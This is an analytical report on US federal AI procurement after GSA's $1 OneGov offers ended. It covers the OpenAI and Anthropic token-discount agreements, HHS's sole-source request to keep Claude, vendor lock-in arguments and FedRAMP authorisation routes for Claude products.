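Until September, agencies had little information to plan with. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), GSA did not answer repeated questions in August about what would follow. Carahsoft told Gemini customers that they would have to renew at a per-user price. It told ChatGPT customers that subscriptions would not renew automatically and that the price would depend on how many users they had. It told Claude customers only the date their access would end.

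Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in May that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools. In August she said that some companies had agreed to extend their offers and others were considering new ones.

The officials in charge do not seem to have expected the $1 price to last. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he didn't think the renewal price was "going to be $1." He said he expected vendors to use the trial period to work out what each agency's usage cost them, and to base the renewal price on that.

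### OpenAI's agreement of 10 September

On 10 September, GSA announced the first replacement, a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that starts on 1 October 2026 and takes 50% off the price of tokens for all ChatGPT models. The discount also applies in cloud environments with FedRAMP authorisation. GSA described the agreement as the first in the next phase of its AI strategy and invited other companies to follow.

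The table compares it with the $1 offer for ChatGPT, as GSA listed that offer in its OneGov catalogue in late August.

| | The $1 offer for ChatGPT | The new agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off tokens |
| Advanced models | Unlimited use for 60 days | Included in the discount |
| Buyers | Federal agencies | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Sellers | Through the Schedule | OpenAI, resellers and cloud marketplaces, with the Schedule available |
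| End date | 30 September 2026 | 31 December 2028 |

Buyers pay no platform-access fee, a charge just for having the service, and have no minimum order or spending commitment. An agency could try ChatGPT on one small task, spend a few hundred dollars and stop.

OpenAI also dropped its licence fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The department with 60,000 staff in the earlier example would have owed $10.8 million a year in licence fees, however little its staff used ChatGPT. Without the fee, it can still give everyone an account, as it could under the $1 offer, and pay only for what they use.

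The agreement includes training and GSA's standard AI terms, which are meant to protect government data. Agencies also get half off some use of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT and that the agreement would extend access to about 23 million. The second figure includes everyone who could have an account, so it is a poor guide to how many will use one.

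GSA's general conditions for OneGov purchases, listed in the same catalogue, also apply. An agency must still obtain quotes and can negotiate below the OneGov price. It can also authorise a contractor in writing to buy at the OneGov price for work on a government contract.

Anthropic's October agreement followed the same pattern, with no minimum spend but a smaller discount on tokens. Wilkinson described it as following OpenAI's lead.

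### GSA's reasons for the change

Laura Stanton, the acting commissioner of GSA's purchasing arm, gave the fullest official explanation in the OpenAI announcement. She said GSA had started the cheap AI deals because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long purchasing process. Now that agencies were making AI part of their regular work, she said, payment by use was "the next logical step". GSA has also said this kind of pricing "scales with actual use".

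This reasonably explains why the trial prices ended, but not quite why GSA chose payment by token over a fee per user, which Carahsoft had led Gemini and ChatGPT customers to expect only weeks before. GSA probably did so partly because the market had changed. Wilkinson reported that private companies had rapidly moved from paying per user to paying by use, so GSA was adopting the way vendors already preferred to sell.

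Vendors have reason to prefer payment by use because they can lose money on heavy users who pay a flat fee, whereas customers who pay by token cover their own heavy use. Agencies that use little also gain, although their bills become harder to predict.

GSA says OneGov has saved roughly $1.68 billion, and it attributes about $1.4 billion of that to the AI agreements. Most of the $1.4 billion came from offers that cost almost nothing. GSA can't count on similar savings from a 50% or 40% discount unless agencies use the services heavily.

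### USAi stops being free

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free platform where agencies could experiment with AI models. Around the start of September 2026, it changed the price on its website to a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). This means agencies pay GSA for the platform and also cover what the model companies charge for their use. GSA did not tell Will how much the fee is.

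GSA argues that USAi is worth paying for because it saves agencies work. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, made this case at a webinar on 27 October, the day of the Anthropic announcement. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Palmer said the platform spares agencies months of purchasing, testing and security approval. He called this the "boring work" and said agencies otherwise solved the same problems repeatedly in separate pilots. He also said GSA was passing on its OneGov savings to USAi customers, but he did not directly address the new charges.

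Palmer's argument is probably strongest for small agencies without the staff to run their own approvals. A large department that only wants ChatGPT can now buy it from OpenAI without a platform fee, so it has less reason to pay GSA for a platform.

USAi was a convenient place to compare Claude with its competitors, but GSA began charging for it in the last weeks of the $1 trial. The timing was unfortunate for agencies that wanted to make that comparison before the trial ended.

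### HHS asks to keep Claude

On 19 October, twelve days before the $1 offer was due to end, HHS announced on SAM.gov, the federal website for contract opportunities, that it intended to give Anthropic a sole-source award to keep Claude running. FedScoop reported that HHS called this "a limited continuity of services award", to last until the department could hold a competition.

HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. It wrote that the "capability is specific to one provider" because Claude belongs to Anthropic and the department needed to continue its existing Claude deployment.

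Only Anthropic can supply Claude, so no other product will do if the need is to keep Claude. But the tasks on HHS's list are ordinary ones for a chatbot, and it is hard to see why ChatGPT, which HHS had rolled out before Claude, could not draft and summarise in October 2026.

For the longer term, HHS planned a blanket purchase agreement with several AI companies, chosen by competition. Such an agreement lets an agency place repeated orders on terms it has already settled. FedScoop could not establish whether the competition had started, or exactly which Claude contracts the interim award would continue. Neither HHS nor Anthropic answered its questions.

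HHS had been preparing for a competition since at least June. Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026) described a plan to test several vendors' most advanced tools at the same time. Each pilot would give up to 1,000 people unlimited use at a fixed price, with an option to expand to 10,000. HHS wanted to see how staff used the tools, what security problems came up and how quickly government customers received new features compared with business customers.

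It also asked for a common unit of AI consumption, which would help agencies compare prices when they pay by use. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and their models may use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so the company with the lowest price per million tokens may not be the cheapest.

The schedule helps explain why HHS needed a stopgap. Proposals for the pilots were due on 2 July. According to a copy of the notice on HigherGov, a contract-tracking site, the pilots had a base period of six months from the award, and their results were to include final recommendations for the larger purchase. Even if HHS had chosen the vendors on the day proposals were due, the six months would have run until January 2027, two months after the $1 offer ended on 31 October.

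Eight days after the notice, Anthropic announced that agencies could immediately buy Claude through the Schedule at 40% off, with no minimum spend. HHS could now keep the service going with a modest order and compare any separate deal with a public price. It would still have to justify asking for Claude by name.

As of early December 2026, HHS had apparently not said publicly whether it went ahead with the award, what it would pay or how long the arrangement would last. It may have signed the award as planned, ordered under the new agreement or done both.

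### The lock-in argument

The argument about lock-in is that a $1 price lets an agency adopt a product without working out what it will cost in later years. Staff then save projects in it, learn to use it and arrange their work around it. When the trial ends, the vendor knows that leaving would mean moving all of this to another product.

This weakens the agency's bargaining position. Suppose a competitor's service would cost $2 million a year, and switching to it would cost another $1 million in staff time and rebuilt software. If the agency looks only at the coming year, it is better off staying with its current vendor at any price below $3 million, so the vendor can charge up to $1 million more than its competitor for the same service. The vendor's advantage shrinks over several years because the agency pays the switching cost only once, but public bodies often budget a year at a time.

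Several people predicted something like this in August 2025. Bob O'Donnell of the analyst firm Technalysis Research expected AI companies to embed their services in agencies' operations and eventually charge more, according to Briefly's *AI bigwigs bow to US gov't demands on pricing*. Ask Sage, which had a commercial interest in stopping the $1 agreements, also warned of lock-in when it protested against them. Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* raised the broader concern that the government was putting speed ahead of safety.

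The most detailed version came from Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specialises in government procurement law. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that the low price makes a deal look safe while the real costs "arrive later". She noted that federal purchasing rules already warn against "buying-in", where a company bids below cost and hopes to recover the loss on later contracts. She advised agencies to settle future terms during the trial and "build the capacity to walk away", because they would lose their leverage at renewal.

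Tillipman thinks agencies face "behavioral lock-in" rather than technical lock-in, meaning that people stay with a product because moving is a nuisance. She said at a webinar in August that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it. Staff who lose an approved tool may well turn to unapproved ones. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

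ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026) describes a fairly close precedent. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered government customers a free security upgrade. Once agencies had installed it, switching to a competitor was so slow and expensive that they had little choice but to pay when the trial ended. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan succeeded "beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft told ProPublica that its only goal was to answer an urgent government request for better security.

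The Microsoft case shows that this can happen on a large scale. Security software is harder to replace than a chatbot, though, because it is connected to almost every computer and account an agency has. Someone who uses Claude to draft letters can switch to ChatGPT the same afternoon. The Microsoft case is a closer comparison for agencies that have built their own software around one model.

GSA denies that OneGov limits competition or creates lock-in. In its list of common questions about the programme, it says that agencies remain free to choose their products, and that companies compete both for OneGov agreements and for each order. Stanton has argued that the old system of separate negotiations reduced the government's leverage.

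GSA and Tillipman are partly talking about different things, because a central negotiator can get a better price from every vendor and still leave a particular office unwilling to switch. GSA's rules require an agency to compare products, but they can't make it compare them seriously if everyone in the office wants to keep what they have.

### How far the HHS case supports it

Tillipman read HHS's notice as an apparent admission that the department depended on Claude. She told FedScoop that if switching was too expensive or too much trouble, HHS had negotiated badly despite all the warnings. She also doubted that such general chatbot services could justify a sole-source award. Wanting to avoid the trouble of switching, she said, is "not a normal justification."

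The HHS case supports her point about dependence. When HHS rolled out Claude in December 2025, it knew the $1 price would end within a year, yet it still had no competitive contract with two weeks left. It said it needed to continue what it already had. But a sole-source award requires that kind of justification, so HHS had a reason to describe Claude as irreplaceable whether or not its staff believed it.

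HHS could probably have managed without Claude, though with some disruption. The department kept working after it cut off access in response to President Trump's February 2026 order, but losing chats and coding projects likely made it keener to avoid another such change.

The evidence is weakest for the last step, where the vendor uses its position to raise the price. Agencies certainly pay far more than they did. At the invented price of $10 per million tokens from the earlier example, a department of 60,000 people who each use a million tokens a month would go from paying $1 to paying $3.6 million a year, even with 50% off. But almost any normal price would be a huge increase on $1, so the increase alone doesn't show that the vendor took advantage of customers who couldn't easily leave.

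State and local governments are a better comparison because they never had the $1 offer. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave them the same percentage discount as federal agencies, so neither company appears to have charged the supposedly dependent federal agencies more than new customers. Both also agreed to terms without a minimum spend, which makes it easier for customers to leave.

HHS's case is therefore decent evidence that a cheap trial can make an agency reluctant to switch, but so far it is poor evidence that the agency pays too much as a result. The price of the interim award would help settle the second point, as would the planned competition, if HHS holds it soon and gives the other companies a real chance to replace Claude. If HHS keeps renewing a "limited" award instead, Tillipman's reading will look much stronger.

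## The terms announced on 27 October 2026

The October agreement gave HHS and other agencies a public discount they could use in planning, although the full terms are harder to find. Anthropic and GSA each announced the agreement on 27 October, and GSA added Claude's new price to its *Buy SI* page. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) combines the two announcements with a report by Christian Robles of the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, who cited a GSA website for the exact end date.

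| Term | Anthropic | GSA |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the discount | 40% | 40% |
| What it applies to | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API | Tokens, on all Claude models available to the government (news release); Claude Enterprise (*Buy SI*) |
| Minimum spend | None | None |
| End date | Not given | January 2029 (*Buy SI*); 31 January 2029 (website cited by Nextgov/FCW) |
| Buyers | All levels of government | All levels of government |
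| How to buy | Directly or through the Schedule now, through cloud providers later | Through a reseller (*Buy SI*) |
| Help with adoption | A new programme | Not on *Buy SI* |

### What the 40% comes off

Anthropic described the discount as 40% off three products, while GSA described it as 40% off token-based usage. For the API, the two descriptions mean the same thing because API customers pay for tokens. They could differ for Claude Enterprise if an agency also has to pay a fee for each user, since a discount on the product would cover that fee and a discount on tokens would not.

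If the agency with 1,000 staff from the first example used $120,000 of tokens a year and paid the invented fee of $20 per user per month, its annual bill before any discount would be $360,000. With 40% off everything, it would pay $216,000. With 40% off tokens alone, it would pay $312,000, a saving of only 13%. If Anthropic has dropped user fees for governments, as OpenAI did, the agency would pay $72,000.

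GSA's wording is safer to budget with because GSA promised less than Anthropic did. Anthropic said that agencies "will be able to pay for the usage they consume", which suggests that usage is the main charge, but it didn't say that usage is the only charge.

It is also unclear which price the 40% discount applies to. The natural reading is Anthropic's list price, the published price per million tokens, but it could be a reseller's price on the Schedule, which may differ. If the list price were $10 and the Schedule price $9, the agency would pay $6 if the discount applied to the list price and $5.40 if it applied to the Schedule price.

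GSA is more specific in parts of its OneGov catalogue, where, for example, it lists a 50% discount from the security company Everfox as coming off the "Commercial List" price. The OpenAI agreement has the same gap as Anthropic's, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), an unsigned blog review of GSA's published terms, because GSA promised 50% off tokens without giving a price per token or naming the price list it used.

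### Three products or one

*Buy SI* lists only Claude Enterprise, so a health agency that needs Claude for Government could easily conclude that it gets no discount. GSA had time to add the other two products, since it last updated the page on 25 November, four weeks after the announcement.

The most likely explanation is that *Buy SI* is a summary with one line for each company's offer. Its OpenAI entry lists only ChatGPT Enterprise, with an instruction to contact a reseller, although OpenAI's discount covers all ChatGPT models and agencies can buy without a reseller.

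GSA also uses product names loosely. Bot Mutiny found the OpenAI agreement listed as "ChatGPT for Government" on another GSA page. In August, GSA listed the $1 offer as "Claude AI for Government - Enterprise AI Solution", which matched the name of neither product in it.

GSA's news release also supports Anthropic's broader version. Constantin reports that, according to GSA, the discount covers all Claude models available to the government. That would be an odd way to describe an offer for Claude Enterprise alone, so Anthropic is probably right about the three products. An agency that wants Claude for Government or the API should still get the seller to confirm the 40% discount in its quote.

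The agreement adds the API, which GSA (2025) did not list in the $1 offer. An agency that builds Claude into its own software can now get a OneGov discount on that use too.

Carahsoft limited the $1 offer to Haiku and Sonnet, but GSA's new wording has no such limit, so the discount should also cover larger models such as Opus. It is less clear whether it covers Mythos, the model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic said in its announcement that a federal security team had used Mythos to find and fix a serious flaw in about two days, but did not say whether the discount applies to it.

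### No minimum spend

Anthropic and GSA each ruled out a slightly different minimum, and both promises apparently apply to agencies. Anthropic said that agencies have no "minimum spend commitment", which concerns what they must spend over the life of a contract. According to Wilkinson, GSA said that no minimum purchase is required, which concerns the size of each order.

Buyers may still face a minimum purchase in practice, at least for Claude for Government, if Anthropic still sells usage in the fixed increments it introduced in July.

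Small orders can otherwise be simple. GSA says agencies can keep using government purchase cards for micro-purchases, and that these should get the same OneGov pricing as larger orders. A team of ten could use a card to buy a few hundred dollars of Claude once its security staff had approved the service.

### The 27-month term

The discount runs for 27 months, until 31 January 2029. Constantin credits both facts to Nextgov/FCW. The exact day is useful because GSA's *Buy SI* gives only the month, and offers don't always run to the end of it. For example, it lists xAI's Grok as available until March 2027, but that offer ends on 14 March.

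The discount and the $1 offer probably overlapped for five days. Anthropic said on 27 October 2026 that agencies could buy at the discount "today", and the $1 offer ended on 31 October. However, counting back 27 months from the discount's end date gives a start date of 1 November.

The term covers eleven months of the 2027 federal financial year, all of 2028 and the first four months of 2029. Agencies can budget for the discount in 2027 and 2028, but they will have to guess what they will pay for most of 2029. The term ends eleven days after the next presidential inauguration, an awkward time to negotiate a renewal. OpenAI's agreement is the same length and ends a month earlier, so agencies that use both products will face both renewals at about the same time.

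### Buyers and ways to buy

Anthropic and GSA both say that federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments can use the discount. GSA describes the federal group as "all federal", but that cannot include the Defense Department while the department excludes Claude.

Anthropic said agencies could immediately order from the company itself or through the Schedule, whereas GSA's page mentions only a reseller. Direct sales are a change from the $1 offer, which agencies could order only through Carahsoft. They also fit GSA's aim of dealing directly with AI makers.

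Anthropic did not say whether it now has its own Schedule contract, which would let agencies order from it under the Schedule's quicker procedures. Without one, a federal agency that wants to buy directly would probably need a separate procurement to get the same 40% discount, so buying through the reseller would be easier. That may be why GSA sends buyers to a reseller.

GSA's page does not name the reseller either. Carahsoft is the obvious candidate, but other resellers may offer Claude now. If only one reseller offers it, an order for Claude by name becomes a sole-source award. The number of resellers should not affect the starting price, because GSA says OneGov gives agencies the same baseline price through every channel.

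Anthropic said the discount would reach cloud providers "in the coming months", but did not give a date or say which providers would take part. Agencies that already use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI normally get their bills from Amazon or Google, so those companies presumably have to add the discount to their own billing first. Until then, these agencies can either wait or, if their security staff allow it, switch to buying from Anthropic.

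Anthropic's statement that the discount applies across "every product surface" was therefore partly a promise. OpenAI's agreement included cloud marketplaces from the start.

### Help with adoption

Anthropic also announced a programme to help agencies set up Claude and get more out of it. The company said that many of its private-sector customers use such programmes and that it would bring them to governments "in the coming weeks". It did not describe the help, give a price or say which agencies would qualify. The programme may be Anthropic's own initiative, in which case GSA could not hold the company to it.

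OpenAI's equivalent is more concrete. Bot Mutiny reports that GSA's summary of the OpenAI agreement lists an OpenAI Academy for government, with training, deployment guidance, reusable materials, webinars and office hours.

### What is not public

Besides user fees, the biggest unknown is whether Anthropic can raise its list prices during the 27 months. A percentage discount doesn't prevent this. If the list price rose by a quarter, from $10 to $12.50 per million tokens, an agency's price would rise from $6 to $7.50. A rise of two-thirds would put the agency back at the original $10. Agencies would also benefit from any cut in list prices. GSA described the OpenAI discount as "stable, discounted pricing", but without a cap on list prices, the price agencies pay could still change.

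It is also unclear whether Anthropic accepted the conditions that OpenAI did. Bot Mutiny found three on GSA's page about the OpenAI agreement:

- "Most-favored" pricing protections, which usually mean that no comparable customer may get a better price.
- A requirement to give GSA data on how much agencies use the product and how much they save.
- A checkpoint after one year to assess progress.

Without the first condition, Anthropic could offer a bank 50% off and leave agencies at 40%, though any agency could still ask for a larger discount. The second condition would let GSA check savings claims such as Anthropic's estimate of $1 billion. GSA may well have asked Anthropic for all three conditions, since the two agreements run for the same length of time and charge in the same way. But GSA got a smaller discount from Anthropic, so the terms are not all the same.

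Anthropic did not mention GSA's standard terms on government data or a platform-access fee, both of which the OpenAI agreement covers. GSA probably included the data terms, because federal policy already directs agencies to protect their data when they buy AI. It is harder to guess how the agreement handles the platform fee.

Anthropic did not mention its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons either, although the Pentagon dispute had been about those limits. They would probably never affect a benefits office, but a law enforcement agency might want to know how Anthropic defines mass surveillance before building a system around Claude.

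Agencies may also want to know whether the 40% discount would continue for orders that run past January 2029, such as a one-year order signed in mid-2028. Under the $1 offer, access ended when the offer did.

Government buyers may already be able to answer some of these questions from GSA's discount sheet, which has the latest details of each OneGov agreement. Only logged-in government users can download the sheet, so taxpayers and competing vendors have to rely on the public summaries.

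### How the news was reported

Most of the coverage repeated the two announcements. Wilkinson's article for FedScoop, published the same day, was the most critical. Wilkinson argued that usage-based pricing replaces one cost problem with another, and cited Gartner and Forrester on unpredictable bills. Wilkinson also mentioned Anthropic's legal battle with the Pentagon, but said the company's relationship with officials elsewhere in the government appeared solid.

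The warnings from the two analyst firms are relevant, but neither firm was assessing this agreement. Gartner issued its warning in June, and Tracy Woo of Forrester was writing in August about an earlier change in Anthropic's pricing. Wilkinson's FedScoop article relied on GSA for the terms and covered only federal agencies, without mentioning that states and cities could also use the discount.

Nextgov/FCW mainly added the agreement's length and end date. According to Constantin, Robles also reported the end of the $1 offer and mentioned HHS's plan for a sole-source award, which gave readers a reason for the timing.

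Constantin's own article appeared in The Next Web on 28 October. It emphasised the extension to state and local governments and the end of the $1 price. It also gave GSA's newer figure for OneGov's total savings, more than $1.8 billion, up from about $1.68 billion in September. The article has little original reporting, but it is the most complete of these accounts because it uses both announcements and takes the rest, with credit, from Nextgov/FCW.

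The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti also covered the agreement, in *Anthropic расширила сотрудничество с правительством США* (2026), relying entirely on Anthropic's statement. Anthropic had written that the discounts "are estimated to save the government $1 billion", without saying who made the estimate. RIA Novosti attributed the figure to Anthropic, as Constantin did, but changed it to "up to" $1 billion, which turned an estimate into a maximum.

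## Which products and federal agencies the discount reaches

The October agreement discounts Claude for Government, Claude Enterprise and Anthropic's own API. Of these, only Claude for Government has federal authorisation for sensitive records, and an agency benefits from the discount only if its security staff will approve the product for its data. Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds is also authorised, but the discount probably doesn't cover it yet.

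The authorisations below come mainly from Anthropic's *Claude for government*, a guide for public-sector customers, as it stood in late November 2026.

| Route | Authorisation | Data it may handle | 40% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | FedRAMP High | Controlled unclassified information and other high-impact unclassified data | Yes |
| Claude Enterprise | None; seeking FedRAMP Moderate | Public information and other data that needs no FedRAMP authorisation | Yes |
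| Claude API from Anthropic | None | Same as Claude Enterprise | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | FedRAMP Moderate in ordinary US regions; FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in GovCloud | In GovCloud, controlled unclassified information and data under arms-export rules | Promised |
| Google Vertex AI | FedRAMP High, with Google's Assured Workloads controls | Controlled unclassified information | Promised |

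GovCloud is the part of Amazon's cloud set aside for US government and other regulated work. Amazon also offers Claude models, including ones Anthropic builds for national security customers, in separate regions for Secret and Top Secret information.

Agencies can connect their software to Claude through a FedRAMP-authorised service if they use Bedrock in GovCloud, but not if they connect to Anthropic directly. Amazon's online marketplace also sells Claude Enterprise and a version of Anthropic's API with Amazon billing, but neither has FedRAMP authorisation.

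The promised discount on Claude bought through cloud providers had apparently not taken effect by late November, when Anthropic was still telling customers that Amazon and Google typically bill per token at their standard prices. Until it does, an agency that wants to build its own software around sensitive records will probably pay full price.

The two applications are also priced differently. Claude for Government has no fee per user, so 40% off tokens is 40% off the whole bill. Claude Enterprise normally costs $20 per user per month, plus usage. It also requires at least 20 users, and Anthropic's guide lists no exception for governments.

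### The September release of Claude for Government

Claude for Government became generally available on 30 September 2026, a month before the $1 offer ended. Claude Code and Cowork had been in public testing there since July. General availability means Anthropic considers the product ready for widespread use, which may matter to a security office reluctant to approve test software.

Staff use it through a desktop application, where they can chat, write software or hand over longer office tasks. It includes web search and connections to other systems, such as Microsoft 365, which administrators control. Administrators can also cap spending and choose which models each person may use. Anthropic has since merged Cowork into the main Claude product and dropped the separate name.

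Two features were still in early access at the release, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available*. One was the command-line version of Claude Code, which programmers run in a text terminal. The other was Claude for Microsoft 365, which is separate from the Microsoft 365 connection that Claude for Government already had.

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) described Claude for Government as having "near-feature parity" with the commercial versions. That seems fair for someone at a desk, but the product has no web or mobile version, so an inspector who works from a phone could use Claude Enterprise in the field but not Claude for Government.

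Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* says new models usually appear within two days of their commercial release. The application runs in Palantir's authorised environment but sends each request to a model on Google's Vertex AI. Google's authorisation covers the infrastructure, not each model, so a new model needs no separate FedRAMP audit. Amazon authorises each model separately, so an agency on Bedrock should check that the model it wants is on Amazon's list.

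Claude for Government offers Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and by early September it also offered Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest frontier model. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) quotes Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's global head of public sector, as saying that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High can use it". Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), announced on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was available in GovCloud for long coding and research tasks.

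Anthropic's page on models also helps explain why Carahsoft limited the $1 offer to Haiku and Sonnet. An agency could have as many accounts as it wanted for $1, but the standard account in what Anthropic called its "federal agency offer" was a "Lite" seat, which excluded Opus and capped how much a person could use Claude in any five-hour period. The October agreement charges for use instead, so Anthropic has less reason to keep agencies from using its expensive models.

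Mythos has tighter restrictions. On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in GovCloud, along with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, for public-sector security teams that pass its checks. An agency's account owner or administrator has to apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). These teams buy through Bedrock, so they probably don't get the 40% discount yet either.

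### Claude Enterprise and FedRAMP 20x

Claude Enterprise is the only Claude product on GSA's *Buy SI* page, but it is one of the two discounted products with the tightest limits on the data agencies can use. GSA can list it because it requires cloud providers only to have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting it. Anthropic is in that process, seeking the Moderate level through FedRAMP 20x.

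FedRAMP began 20x in 2025 as a faster route to authorisation. It relies more on automated evidence that security controls work and less on long documents. Companies do not need a federal agency to sponsor them. In August 2025, FedRAMP started giving priority to AI chat services that federal workers would use routinely. According to GSA (2025), a service had to be in demand within government, be part of the Multiple Award Schedule and be able to meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months of qualifying.

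Claude joined the Schedule that same month, yet Claude Enterprise was still "in process" in late November 2026, and Anthropic had no confirmed timeline. OpenAI (2026) had announced 20x Moderate authorisation for both ChatGPT Enterprise and its API much earlier, on 27 April. Anthropic has not explained the difference. President Trump's February order may have slowed Anthropic's application, and the company may have felt less urgency because Claude for Government was already authorised at the High level.

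Claude Enterprise's FedRAMP review is still "in process", a status that grants no partial authorisation, so an agency that uses it now needs its own security staff to do more of the work and accept more of the risk. This is reasonable when the task is drafting press releases or summarising published research. Few security officers would want to take on that risk for criminal justice or federal tax records, and Anthropic says agencies with such data typically use an authorised version.

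Anthropic offers customers an outside assessor's letter on how well Claude Enterprise meets a federal standard for protecting controlled unclassified information. The standard is for organisations outside government, so the letter is more useful to a contractor than to an agency. Anthropic says that the letter is not a government authorisation and that customers must judge whether it is enough.

Federal rules generally require at least moderate protection for controlled unclassified information, so moderate authorisation would let many offices choose Claude Enterprise, which has web and mobile versions and gets new features earlier. Offices with high-impact data would still need Claude for Government or a cloud provider. So would offices building their own software on sensitive data, because Anthropic has announced a 20x application for Claude Enterprise but not for its API.

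### A civilian office with sensitive records

The benefits office from the first example wants Claude to sort letters and draft replies. The letters contain names, addresses, bank details and sometimes medical information. A federal office generally has to treat such records as controlled unclassified information, which in practice rules out Claude Enterprise and Anthropic's own API for now and leaves the office with two realistic choices.

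Its caseworkers could use Claude for Government, which the office can buy at 40% off today. The security staff would first request the authorisation documents from FedRAMP, where the product might be hard to find because it is listed under Palantir's name. Anthropic also provides a guide to secure settings and, under a confidentiality agreement, a summary of its penetration test, in which testers try to break in. The office then decides for itself whether to authorise the system.

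A caseworker would open a folder of letters in the application. Administrators can restrict which folders it can use. The application sends the text of a letter to the model inside the FedRAMP High environment and gets back a draft. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, the service records that a request took place but not what it contained. The conversation stays on the caseworker's computer, where Anthropic can't read it.

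Some of the risks remain with the office:

- Web search sends queries outside the authorised environment. It is off until an administrator enables it. Claude then removes identifying details from each query and, by default, asks the user to approve the exact text. A hurried caseworker could still approve one that names a claimant.
- The application has no built-in filter to stop staff from entering information they shouldn't. The office would have to use its own network controls.
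- Each conversation exists only on the computer where it took place. If the office needs to keep it as a record, it has to back it up.

One advantage of local storage is that an agency should still have its files if it suddenly has to stop using Claude for Government. In February, HHS staff lost chats and coding projects after the department cut off access.

The second choice is to automate the work with software that sends every incoming letter to Claude and gives a caseworker the draft reply. The office would need the API through Bedrock or Vertex AI, where it would probably pay the standard price for now. If its usage came to $200,000 a year at that price, going without the discount would cost the office about $6,700 a month. Starting with the desktop application would let it test whether the drafts are any good while it waits for the discount.

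### A Defense Department office

An Army office that wanted the same kind of help with personnel files would need a service at Impact Level 4 or above, because those files are controlled unclassified information. Claude for Government does not qualify, despite its FedRAMP High authorisation, and Anthropic has listed Vertex AI only at level 2. The remaining option is Bedrock in GovCloud, where some Claude models are authorised for levels 4 and 5.

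The Army office still can't order Claude while the Defense Department excludes it, so the office can't use the discount. If the exclusion ended, the office could buy an authorised model through Bedrock, but it wouldn't get the discount until Amazon applied it.

Anthropic keeps adding services for military-grade data, which other customers could use even though the department, the most obvious customer, can't buy them. The November release in GovCloud was the first that let approved customers use Mythos on work subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology. An aerospace company may have ITAR designs for customers other than the department. Civilian agencies also do classified work, and Carlson said in September that Mythos and Opus would be available "on the high side", which generally means classified systems. Anthropic may also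 want to be ready if the courts or the department change course.

### What the usage figures leave out

Anthropic said in October that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude, that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown eightfold since February, and that federal civilian use had grown 20-fold in a year.

The 500 organisations are not all federal, and Anthropic did not say how many are. It also did not define an organisation or say how much one has to use Claude to count. HHS might count once, or the FDA and its other agencies might each count separately. A town hall with one account could count the same as a department with tens of thousands. Most of the 500 probably did not start using Claude through the $1 offer, since states and cities were not eligible for it and federal agencies had placed only about 120 orders for all companies' OneGov AI offers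 by May.

Without a starting number, eightfold growth could mean going from 1,000 weekly users to 8,000, which would be tiny in a government with more than two million civilian employees, or from 20,000 to 160,000, which would be substantial. Not all of the users work for the federal government, since state and local agencies and government contractors can also buy the product.

The 20-fold figure is even harder to interpret because "usage" could mean people, conversations or tokens. If it means tokens, a few programmers could account for much of the growth. In the earlier example of an agency with 1,000 staff, the 50 heavy users almost tripled the agency's total without any new accounts. Claude Code became available in Claude for Government in July, which could have had a similar effect.

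All three figures are probably accurate, and use has clearly grown a lot. But they come from a vendor's sales announcement, and readers can't tell from them what share of federal workers use Claude or how much agencies will spend at the new price.

### The federal examples

Anthropic gave two federal examples, both about cybersecurity. In one, a federal security team used Mythos to find and fix a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a critical system. The work took about two days, and human testers had missed the flaw a month earlier. In the other, a security professional at "a major agency" found and fixed bugs in critical financial systems.

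The first example is impressive if the human testers examined the same part of the system, but Anthropic did not say whether they did. Penetration tests usually have a fixed scope and a deadline, so even competent testers can miss a flaw. It would also help to know how many false alarms the team had to check. The second example has no numbers, and neither story can be checked because Anthropic did not name the agencies. Agencies have good reason not to publicize weaknesses in their systems.

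The federal team must also have got access to Mythos by some route other than GovCloud, since the model only became available there a month after the announcement. Anthropic did not say what that route was.

Booz Allen, a government contractor that took part in Anthropic's earlier limited-access programme, said one analyst used Mythos to review eight production systems in twelve days. The company estimated that this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Anthropic reported that some organisations in the programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, but it did not say how many were in government systems.

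These accounts make it fairly plausible that Claude can help federal security teams. They are not evidence that it can help the benefits office, because neither federal example involves letters, claims or other paperwork. The announcement's other examples with measured results, such as Utah's trial of Claude Code, come from the states.

### Agencies known to use Claude

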